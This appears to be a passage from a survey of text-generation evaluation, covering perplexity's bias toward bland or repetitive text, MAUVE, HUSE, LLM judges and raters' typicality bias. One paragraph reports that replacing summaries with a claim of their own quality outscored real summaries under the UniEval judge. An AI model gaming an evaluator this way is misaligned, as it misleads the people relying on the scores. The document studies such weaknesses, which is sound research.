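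Their second argument, which doesn't depend on length, is that perplexity penalizes confident mistakes so severely that a more accurate model can score worse. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Another answers 85 percent correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. The first has a perplexity of 1.65 and the second 2.01. The second would need to be right about 89 percent of the time to match the first model's perplexity.

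In one experiment, researchers trained a small Transformer to detect whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps. On strings no longer than those in training, lower perplexity went with better performance (a correlation of −0.94). On strings eight times as long, the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity went with worse performance. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities, so selecting by perplexity would have ruled it out.

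These results have limited relevance to writing. The theorem proves that the miscopied strings exist but doesn't show how common they are, and copying, unlike writing, has only one right answer. The theorem also concerns a model's perplexity on correct answers, so it doesn't cover separate scoring models or bland text. In the second argument, the bias runs the other way, because perplexity on correct answers can favour a less confident model, while generative perplexity favours a more concentrated one. The paper is a good reason to be careful with held-out perplexity on long or unfamiliar text, but it doesn't strengthen the case that generative perplexity rewards blandness.

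### Choosing settings by the score

Defenders of generative perplexity can reply that the collapsed optimum matters little in practice, because nobody trains a generator to minimize the score. Many researchers compute it only after they have made their decisions. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of models' sentences. It chose settings using a measure of success that also penalized degenerate text, then reported perplexity, which rose slightly in most cases. Pan and colleagues likewise used perplexity to measure the side effects of steering.

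This defence is reasonable, but the entropy term affects the score whether or not anyone optimizes it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues found a case in which variety fell by accident in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024). Earlier papers had reported that masked diffusion models, which start from blanks, could beat ordinary left-to-right models on generative perplexity if they took enough steps.

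The cause was a numerical error. To draw a token, the software combined each token's probability with random noise, and 32-bit arithmetic cut off the rare large noise values needed for an improbable token to be chosen. The samplers therefore chose probable tokens more often than they should have. In a test with 2,048 steps, text from the faulty sampler had a perplexity of 31.24 and a unigram entropy of 5.17. With 64-bit arithmetic, perplexity rose to 126.11 and entropy to 5.66. Putting the cutoff back into the 64-bit version lowered perplexity to 28.64, which confirmed the cause. With correct sampling, text from the diffusion models had perplexities of around 100, while text from comparable left-to-right models stayed below 40.

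Perplexity made the error look like an improvement, although nobody had set out to exploit the score. In theory, more sampling steps should improve the samples, and perplexity did fall as researchers added steps. It dropped below 15 as the number of steps approached 50,000, where Zheng, Chen and colleagues found a sample made up largely of the word "lane".

Choosing settings by perplexity is a mild form of optimization. It will rarely end in a single repeated text, because it can only pick from the available settings, but it favours the ones that come closest to that. Franca and Tong ran two recent diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, with increasing numbers of steps. Both reached lower perplexities than human text while moving further from human text on a separate statistical measure. CoBit-M's samples became more alike, and ELF-B's became more repetitive. Choosing the number of steps by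 perplexity would therefore have made the output less like human writing.

Temperature, which controls how strongly a sampler prefers probable tokens, is another such choice. In *Generative Frontiers*, changing it by 0.1 or less overturned the ranking of three diffusion models. Some later work tries to remove the advantage of a lower temperature. Before comparing perplexities, *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) samples in 64-bit arithmetic and raises its own model's temperature until the output has about the same unigram entropy as its rivals' output.

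Perplexity scores can influence which steering method researchers choose and how strongly they apply it. *Angular Steering* (2025) compares two ways of steering and treats lower, steadier perplexity as evidence of coherence, though it also reports that the other method often produced gibberish. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests choosing the strength that has the most effect while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a threshold.

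*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) picks the steering strength with the greatest effect, provided that perplexity under Qwen2-7B is below 100 and an LLM judge's fluency rating is at least half its normal level. In four results for one diffusion model, the chosen settings had perplexities between 89.9 and 100.0, so the perplexity limit probably determined how hard the researchers could steer.

An upper limit on perplexity catches incoherent text but not repetition, as Jeong (2026) illustrates in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*. Jeong steered nine small models towards various emotions at two strengths, one ten times the other, and used an external language model to compute the perplexity of their output. The table gives the results for the four models tuned to follow instructions.

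| Steered model | Perplexity, weak steering | Perplexity, strong steering | Jeong's description of the strongly steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 28.7 | 1252.9 | incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.8 | 958.8 | incoherent |
| Gemma-2 2B | 47.5 | 41.4 | coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B | 60.5 | 19.6 | repeated words |

A limit of 100 would correctly reject Llama and Qwen but accept both Gemma models, and the repetitive one would score best. Jeong suggests that the small fall for Gemma-2 may mean steering made its text more coherent, but a loss of variety could also have caused it. The fluency judge in *Steering Without Breaking* might well catch repeated words. That paper also describes perplexity as better when closer to the unsteered baseline, so a large fall would count as a fault, but its selection rule sets no lower limit.

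## The case for comparison with human text and for capable judges

A generator can defeat generative perplexity even if the metric is changed to penalize departures from the level of human text in either direction. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built one that picks the first 15 percent of a text's tokens at random, then chooses the rest to bring the perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing. Its perplexity differed from the human figure by 0.05, compared with 0.9 to 11.2 for four sizes of GPT-2 with a standard sampling method.

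Some researchers conclude that evaluators should instead compare a whole collection of outputs with a collection of human text. Others would prompt a capable language model to choose the better text.

### How MAUVE compares two collections

A generator can differ from people in two ways. It can write things that people hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, and it can fail to write things that people do write. If P is the distribution of human text and G is the generator's, KL(G‖P) measures the first difference and KL(P‖G) the second. MAUVE combines the two in one number:

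1. Collect several thousand human texts and as many outputs from the model.
2. Run every text through an encoder, a language model that supplies an embedding of the text. The usual encoder is GPT-2 Large.
3. Pool the two collections and sort the texts into clusters, typically 500, so that texts with similar embeddings fall together.
4. Count the fraction of each collection that falls in each cluster. These two histograms stand in for P and G.
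5. Mix the histograms in some proportion λ, giving M = λP + (1 − λ)G, and compute KL(G‖M) and KL(P‖M).
6. Plot the point with coordinates exp(−5 × KL(G‖M)) and exp(−5 × KL(P‖M)). Repeat for every λ between 0 and 1 to trace a curve, the divergence frontier. MAUVE is the area under it.

The mixture is needed because a direct KL divergence becomes infinite if one collection has texts in a cluster where the other has none. The constant 5 only spreads the scores over a readable range. Identical histograms score 1, and very different ones score close to 0.

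In the earlier example, people produced one output 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If each output is its own cluster and a generator always gives the first, an even mixture M of the human distribution P and the generator's distribution G is (0.8, 0.2). KL(G‖M) is then 0.22 and KL(P‖M) is 0.10, so the curve passes through (0.33, 0.59). The generator's score is the area under the whole curve, 0.41. The generator that gives the first output 80 percent of the time scores 0.97, and the one that matches people scores 1. Generative cross-entropy ranked the three generators in the opposite order.

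MAUVE also did well on actual model output. When GPT-2's largest version always chose its most probable token, which makes it repeat itself, MAUVE was 0.02. Sampling from its full distribution gave 0.88, and nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable tokens, gave 0.94. Ranking by distance from human perplexity put the repetitive text ahead of the text sampled from the full distribution. The generator built to match human perplexity scored 0.06 on MAUVE.

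Pillutla and colleagues then had 214 crowd workers compare continuations from eight combinations of model size and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the workers' ranking of how human-like the text was, and at 0.81 with their ranking of how interesting it was. For distance from human perplexity, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.64. Eight combinations is a small sample, and all of them used GPT-2. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, a follow-up by Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), allowed for variation between repeated runs. In the worst case, MAUVE's correlation for human-likeness fell to 0.86, not far above perplexity's.

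### What the encoder and the clusters capture

MAUVE therefore still relies on GPT-2, but uses it as an encoder, which does not reward text for being predictable. This use also seems less biased towards text from related models. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the smallest GPT-2, used as a scoring model, gave lower perplexity to text from a model of its own size than to text from larger versions. By contrast, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues compared news articles by GPT-2 and by Grover, a model trained on news, and found that embeddings from both GPT-2 and Grover placed Grover's articles closer to real ones.

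A weak encoder can also miss errors early in a passage. He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens in each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages with random ones. With GPT-2 as the encoder, MAUVE fell from 0.961 to 0.005 when the random tokens were at the end of the passage, but only to 0.949 when they were at the beginning. The standard method uses the embedding at the final token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text, so an early error has little effect on the embedding. With RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, the same early error cut the score to 0.037. In Franca and Tong's comparison of diffusion models, where these measures often disagree, changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth.

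The clusters discard information too. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) show that the KL divergence between two cluster histograms cannot exceed the divergence between the underlying distributions of text, because the histograms omit differences within each cluster. They found that the histogram divergence was a poor approximation of the full divergence in practice, but agreed with human ratings better than estimates of the full divergence did. They also found that simpler formulas worked as well as the area under the frontier, and concluded that MAUVE's success comes mostly from the clusters rather than the frontier.

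Pimentel and colleagues tested what the clusters capture by altering human articles and comparing them with unaltered ones. Shuffling the words made a large difference, and so did swapping the first halves of different articles, which leaves each sentence intact but breaks the article's coherence. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference, and articles without these words scored as closer to human text than GPT-2 XL's fluent output did.

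None of these alterations made the text vaguer, so the experiment doesn't show whether MAUVE detects bland text. Changing "London" to "Tromsø" would probably leave an article in the same cluster, in which case the MAUVE score wouldn't change. That is an improvement on perplexity, but the score might also stay the same if a model replaced specific names with vague phrases, provided its articles stayed coherent and covered the usual range.

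*Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) may therefore go too far in saying that tuning a model's sampling settings cannot "hack" MAUVE. One obvious trick does fail, since *RankGen* (2022) reports that choosing among sampled continuations by perplexity lowered MAUVE and increased repetition. But MAUVE ignores differences within clusters, so it can improve while large errors remain. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) warns that both MAUVE and generative perplexity can improve in this way.

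### Why human ratings miss a loss of variety

Human ratings can miss a lack of variety because people usually rate outputs one at a time. A model that always produced one memorized good sentence would get the same ratings as a model that could write every sentence of that quality. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) make this argument in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* and propose a remedy, HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities.

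HUSE measures how well a classifier can separate human sentences from the model's. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier needs only the probability that a person would write a sentence and the probability that the model would, and it labels the sentence human whenever the first is higher. The second probability comes from the model. HUSE estimates the first by averaging 20 crowd workers' ratings of how typical the sentence is. On sentences from Reddit, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's actual frequency.

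The team collected 100 human sentences and 100 model sentences for each test. They plotted each sentence by its average rating and its log-probability per word under the model, then classified it as human or model text by the origin of its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score. Any drop in the score from adding the model's probabilities must come from missing variety, so the variety score is 1 + HUSE − quality.

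| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Lowering the temperature brought both models close to human writing when they were judged by ratings alone. But once the classifier also had the model's probabilities, it misclassified only 13 percent of the headlines. The model had almost stopped being able to write one real headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", because it gave a very low probability to "front office" as a name for a football club's president and general manager. Crowd workers rated this headline no lower than the model's clumsier one for the same story, so the ratings did not reveal that the model had lost the unusual phrase.

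HUSE is expensive, since each row of the table required 4,000 ratings. It also needs the exact probability of each output, which diffusion models can't provide. Because workers rate how typical a sentence is, a good but unusual sentence can get a low rating.

### What comparison with human text costs

Both methods need suitable human text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered models towards 60 concepts, such as carrots and socks, while the models answered general prompts like "Tell a story". They decided against MAUVE because it would have required human writing about each concept in every context and style the model might use, which would have been complicated and expensive to produce.

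MAUVE also needs a lot of text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 samples from each source, each at least 256 tokens long and preferably 512. Smaller samples make a model's text look closer to human text than it is. The 20-token continuations in the *DExperts* toxicity test would be far too short. The follow-up paper also advises using the scores only to compare models with one another, because the absolute value changes with the number of samples and other settings.

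A more basic objection is that these methods count every departure from human text as an error, even when it is an improvement. In the example with two outputs, suppose the second is an insult that people use 40 percent of the time. A model trained never to use it still gets a MAUVE of 0.41. Comparing a detoxified model with ordinary web text would likewise penalize it for doing what its developers wanted.

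MAUVE's developers accept this limit. They call likeness to human text a "surrogate goal", chosen because creativity and coherence are hard to define mathematically, and they advise against using the score when only the quality of each output matters. As an example, they cite a 2022 study of contrastive search, a method that picks each token from a short list of probable candidates. People preferred its text to that of nucleus sampling, but its MAUVE score was lower. The developers attribute this to contrastive search leaving out the occasional surprising words that people use. As a partial solution, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest taking the reference text from experts instead of the general public. For a detoxified model, the reference could be web text without the insults. This approach requires someone to decide what good text looks like before the comparison starts.

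### Asking a judge in words

An LLM judge needs no collection of human text for comparison. Franca and Tong argue for judges over generative perplexity, which uses a model in place of a human reader and likelihood in place of quality. A judge also replaces the human reader, but the researcher asks it about quality directly instead of relying on likelihood.

The steering study by Macocco and colleagues shows how much replacing perplexity with a capable judge can matter. They asked a judge, OLMo2-32B, to rate the fluency of each continuation as 0, 1 or 2. To check the judge, they rated about 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them, and the judge's ratings matched theirs in 85 percent of cases. They also computed perplexity with OLMo2-13B, which has about 17 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the correlation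 between perplexity and judged fluency was zero.

Perplexity misjudged both repetitive and original text. Some steered models repeated sentences like "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which made their text predictable and their perplexity low. Models trained instead on sentences about the concept sometimes had high perplexity because their writing was original. One described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Replacing GPT-2 with a much larger scoring model did not solve the problem.

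A judge's verdict depends on the question it is asked. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with two separate prompts. One asks whether a text reads easily and tells the judge to ignore relevance, accuracy and style. The other asks whether the text does what the user requested. A judge given only the first prompt should give the bland film review full marks. To detect bland text, a researcher has to ask the judge about specific information, as the Meena team did with its human raters.

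However, judging texts one at a time cannot reveal a loss of variety. Franca and Tong show that their proof about perplexity applies to any score that rates outputs separately, so a generator can get the best possible score by repeatedly producing the text the judge rates highest. They therefore recommend reporting diversity measures alongside a judge's ratings.

A text can also influence a judge by making claims about its own quality. He et al. tested UniEval, an early system that asks a model yes-or-no questions about a summary and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. When they replaced the summaries with a statement that this was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary, it scored 0.905 overall, compared with 0.864 for real summaries by people. Current judges may be harder to fool this way, but a scoring model isn't asked a question, so a text can't fool it by supplying the answer.

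Judges also have biases, and researchers have measured several. In the steering study, one disagreement between the judge and the human raters is directly relevant to bland text. The judge gave continuations higher scores for following their prompts, and in 176 cases it gave full marks where the raters gave only 1. Most of these continuations just elaborated on the prompt's wording. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" defined belief without explaining any particular one.

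## Whether people prefer the text that a model finds likely

Researchers check both perplexity and LLM judges against human ratings, so the case against perplexity depends partly on what people like to read. If readers prefer predictable text, a score that rewards it measures something they value. Early chatbots gave researchers a strong reason to doubt that readers prefer predictable text, because the chatbots' most probable replies were so often useless.

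### Dull replies and endless loops

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and examined the replies with the highest average log-probability per token. This is average surprisal with the sign reversed, so values closer to zero mean more predictable replies. For the message "How old are you?", "I don't know" scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64, or perplexities of 2.2 and 5.2. On messages from film scripts, four stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of the chatbot's replies.

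Phrases such as "I don't know" are common in conversation, though only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained that one. Li's later thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), adds that good replies differ from one another more than dull ones do, so each good reply gets a smaller share of the probability.

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply T to a message S that maximizes:

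log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The second term contains the probability of the reply when the message is unknown, and λ sets how heavily to penalize replies that would fit any message. Suppose "I don't know" follows 2 percent of questions about age and 1 percent of all messages, while "Twenty-five" follows 0.4 percent of questions about age and 0.002 percent of all messages. With λ at 1, the formula ranks replies by the ratio of the first figure to the second. The ratio is 2 for "I don't know" and 200 for "Twenty-five", so the more specific reply scores higher.

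The formula can also favour ungrammatical replies, because they are improbable when the message is unknown. The team therefore had to restrict the penalty to the first few words. A second version started from a list of mostly grammatical candidates and also scored each one by how well it predicted the message.

Crowd workers compared this second version with the ordinary chatbot on 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred it by a small but statistically significant margin. However, Li and colleagues had told the workers to prefer specific replies. The result shows that the method made replies more specific, but not that people would have preferred them without the instruction. The team chose not to report perplexity because they had designed the method to move away from the replies an ordinary model makes likely.

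*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, choosing tokens in various ways, and computed the perplexity of the continuations under the same model.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
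| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

Human writing was far less predictable than the output of beam search. It rarely stays highly predictable for many words in a row before it moves to a less probable and more informative word. The paper suggests that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, a principle it takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. If so, training a larger model in the same way would not make its most probable text good.

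HUSE was highest for the method whose perplexity was closest to that of human text. This doesn't show which text readers prefer, because HUSE also penalizes lost variety. Hashimoto and colleagues found that the lower temperature did better on ratings alone.

### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how people's ratings of text change across the whole range of likelihood. They had the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continue the first 20 words of news articles for 30 tokens. They selected 100 continuations with widely varying log-probabilities and asked 146 crowd workers to rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

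Average ratings rose with likelihood until the log-probability of the whole continuation reached −58.09, and then fell. The team calls this fall the likelihood trap. For a continuation of 30 tokens, that log-probability corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9.

One prompt, about the American football team the Atlanta Falcons, ended with "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". A continuation with a log-probability of −14 put the team "in the thick of the NFC South race" and then repeated the prompt. One at −74 compared the team with its 2010 side and named a leading defender. A continuation at the improbable end was nonsense that began "mental Tough O'Rourke Tough apology assessment". The paper doesn't give its log-probability, but similar nonsense after another prompt had −229. These log-probabilities correspond to perplexities of 1.6 for the repetitive text, 11.8 for the reasonable text and about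 2,000 for the second piece of nonsense.

The most probable text is repetitive, which is not the same as bland. A reader who dislikes seeing the prompt repeated might still be content with a fluent but uninformative sentence. The reasonable example is also on the rising side of the curve, where likelier text got better ratings on average. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike the most probable text, but not that they dislike bland text.

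The turning point is also too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The curve has only 20 points, each an average over five continuations. In a separate check of workers' comparisons, agreement was just under 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under the same model in the earlier experiment, so ratings may have kept rising for text somewhat more predictable than human writing. This comparison is rough because the earlier passages were longer.

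Ordinary sampling rarely reaches the trap. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5 percent of the model's random samples were more probable than the turning point, but for some others nearly half were, so a single threshold does not suit every prompt. In a larger experiment, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues collected more than 38,000 paired ratings of text from 20 combinations of sampling method and setting. Sampling from all tokens produced the most varied and least predictable text and the lowest ratings, and ratings generally improved as variety fell. Over most of the range a researcher would use, people therefore preferred text that was more probable under the model.

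Likelihood still did not fully predict people's preferences. The team used different sampling methods to produce pairs of continuations with the same length and log-probability, and therefore the same perplexity. Workers clearly preferred text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to text sampled from the unaltered distribution.

### Text with the right amount of information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation for the turning point. Their "expected information hypothesis" is that text which reads as human usually carries about as much information as human text does on average. If p is the distribution of human text and H(p) its entropy, such a text y should satisfy, for some margin ε:

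H(p) − ε ≤ −log p(y) ≤ H(p) + ε

They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than 10^28 sequences have that mix, so real flips almost always come close to it, and 100 heads in a row would look wrong. By analogy, the most probable text may look wrong because it is so unlike what people normally write.

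Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on news summaries and stories. For the stories, they fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2, generated text in several ways, and estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random samples. Five people rated each story from 0 to 7 for fluency and naturalness. The human story and the three best-rated generated stories fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than random samples did. Texts within that range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. Both differences were statistically significant.

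This is good evidence that text can be too predictable, but very weak evidence that it can be too surprising. Most of the generation methods favour probable tokens, so fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts were too surprising to fall within the band. Much of the predictable text came from methods such as beam search, which tend to produce loops, so the ratings may again reflect repetition. Ratings of fluency and naturalness also don't measure whether a story is interesting or specific.

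Meister and colleagues assume that text must be human-like to be good, but not that this is enough. Their hypothesis therefore can't be used to test whether text is good. The generator that Pillutla and colleagues built to match human perplexity illustrates this.

### Reward against likelihood

The experiments described so far used raw predictors or models fine-tuned on examples. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on human preferences. It derives a trade-off between the reward such a model gets and the probability of its text under the original model.

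Preference training typically raises a model's average score from a reward model while penalizing it for moving away from the original model. Let p(y) be the probability of text y under the original model, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is a model q with:

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

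log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

If we draw many texts from q, the average of log q(y) will approach −H(q), the entropy of q with the sign reversed. For N texts, the chance of missing it by more than a given margin is at most a constant divided by N. Averaging the other side as well gives:

average log p(y) + (average r(y))/β ≈ log Z − H(q)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which texts we drew, so a large sample with a higher average log-probability under the original model must have a lower average reward. If β is 0.1, a sample whose average log-probability is 5 nats lower has an average reward 0.5 higher.

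The equation doesn't imply that the trade-off is large. With enough texts from one fixed model, both averages settle near their expected values, so samples differ very little. Larger differences require changing how the text is sampled, which can also change the right-hand side of the equation. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the trade-off is in practice.

Tan and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful, the original model, and the reward model from that training. They generated 2,000 answers with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. More probable answers tended to have higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38 among individual answers, but the correlation was −0.93 among whole collections of answers. Higher temperatures produced less probable text with a higher average reward.

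Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship reverses after data are grouped. Suppose a model produces two answers at one temperature, with log-probabilities of −60 and −140 and rewards of 3.0 and 1.0, and two at a higher temperature, with log-probabilities of −80 and −160 and rewards of 3.5 and 1.5. At each temperature, the more probable answer has the higher reward, and the correlation across all four answers is positive. But the average log-probability and reward are −100 and 2.0 at the lower temperature and −120 and 2.5 at the higher one, so the group with the lower average log-probability has the higher average reward.

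This matters for the steering and detoxification papers, which usually compare average perplexity between collections. The collection with the lower perplexity may not be the better one, even if likelier answers are generally better.

Several features of the experiment limit how well the −0.93 correlation supports this argument. The rewards came from a model, so nobody knows whether people would have preferred the high-temperature answers. Tan and colleagues computed the correlation over 50,000 collections, but they resampled these from the same 25 sets of answers, so the result depends on only 25 settings. They also used the total log-probability of each answer, which falls as an answer gets longer. Reward models can be biased towards long answers, so length could account for some of the correlation. Using perplexity, which averages over tokens, would remove much of the effect of length.

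### Raters' taste for familiar text

Evidence from preference data points the other way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers have a "typicality bias", a preference for familiar wording even when it makes an answer no better. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as truer. To measure the bias, they split the reward into two parts and a noise term, omitted here:

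r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness and p(y) is its probability under a raw text predictor. If α is positive, raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

The team used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness, and computed the average log-probability per token of each answer under two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which the chance that the first answer is rated more helpful is:

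1 / (1 + exp(−α × d))

In this formula, d is the first answer's average log-probability minus the second's. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. When d rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above, the first answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, α was still between 0.46 and 0.49.

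When d = 1, one answer has 2.7 times the perplexity of the other. With α at 0.57, raters would then choose the more predictable answer 64 percent of the time. Two of the steering papers reported a 15 percent difference in perplexity, for which the figure is 52 percent. Those papers used other scoring models and other kinds of text, so the 52 percent is only a rough estimate.

One of two equally correct answers may still be more useful because it is clearer, better organized or more complete. Clear writing is often more predictable, so the regression would count some of that real advantage as bias. Correctness also captures very little of what makes a poem or a joke good. The result is strong evidence that likelier answers get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters are making a mistake.

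Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested five smaller models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs. The rates were lowest, at most 56.4 percent, for human comparisons of summaries. With 2,500 pairs the margin of error is about two points, so 51.6 percent is indistinguishable from chance. These tests are weaker evidence about human taste than the HelpSteer regression, because they didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

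Preference training can turn a small bias into a large loss of variety. Substituting the two-part reward into the formula for the ideal trained model gives:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power of p(y) affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the original model tells one of two equally good jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the split more uneven. The measured value of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the regression used log-probability per token and the formula uses the total. *Verbalized Sampling* shows an extreme case in which an assistant, asked five times for a joke about coffee, gave the same joke about a mugging every time.

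### How both findings can hold

The trade-off and the typicality bias are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Raters in the HelpSteer data compared individual answers to the same prompt and tended to prefer the likelier ones. Tan and colleagues found the same positive relationship among individual answers, and found a negative correlation only when they compared averages across sampling settings.

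The two formulas also work together. If the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, the equation for large samples becomes:

(1 + α/β) × average log p(y) + (average u(y))/β ≈ constant

When average log-probability falls by 1 nat, the average reward rises by β, but average usefulness has to rise by α + β, because it must also make up for the lost familiarity. In this model, a taste for predictable text therefore makes the trade-off between likelihood and usefulness steeper.

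The likelihood trap doesn't contradict the bias toward likely text either. People can prefer the more ordinary of two competent answers and still reject one that keeps repeating a phrase. Answers in preference datasets are mostly readable and rarely that repetitive, so they probably fall in the range where ratings rise with likelihood.

The results also depend on what raters are asked to judge. The workers who compared chatbots for Li and colleagues were told to favour specific replies, and they did. The HelpSteer raters judged helpfulness, and the story raters judged fluency and naturalness, which a vague text can easily have. None of these results shows what a reader would choose after seeing many outputs.

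*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Doshi and Hauser found that help from AI could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to each other.

Raters' taste is probably not the only cause of this sameness. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists typicality bias among the causes, but also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring "Elias/lighthouse" pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Post-training also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on examples could leave a model less or more varied than the text it was meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

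If raters do favour familiar wording, their agreement with perplexity scores is weaker evidence than it appears that perplexity measures quality. The scoring model and the raters could agree because both score familiar text highly, whether or not it is informative. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare texts that are equally fluent but differ in how much information they contain.

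## Which good texts a weak or old model marks down

Another way to find a scoring model's biases is to test it on writing that people have already judged good. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from WikiText, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia articles that editors have rated "good" or "featured". If perplexity measured quality, the passages should all have scored about the same, but most of those shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Longer passages had lower perplexities, which became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

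Short texts score badly partly because the scoring model has little context to predict from. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero, separately and together. On its own, the first had a perplexity of 77.3, and the second, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity", had 187.9. Together they had 60.6, which implies that the second sentence had a perplexity of only about 40 with the first as context.

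An intervention that only shortens a model's answers can raise their perplexity. The *DExperts* test uses 20-token continuations, which fall in the length range where perplexity is least stable.

Wang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the passages by repeating their last few tokens. Average perplexity fell every time, when it should have risen.

| Change to each passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
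|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last token repeated 3 times | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated once | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating one token once raised perplexity in 70 percent of the passages, as it should, but the average fell by almost half because a few extreme passages dominated it. The standard deviation of the original perplexities was 3,546, more than eight times the mean. A paper that averages perplexity over many outputs can have the same problem. Reporting the median, or averaging surprisal before taking the exponential, makes the result less sensitive to a few very short or strange texts. Neither would have helped with the longer repeats, which lowered perplexity in nearly every passage.

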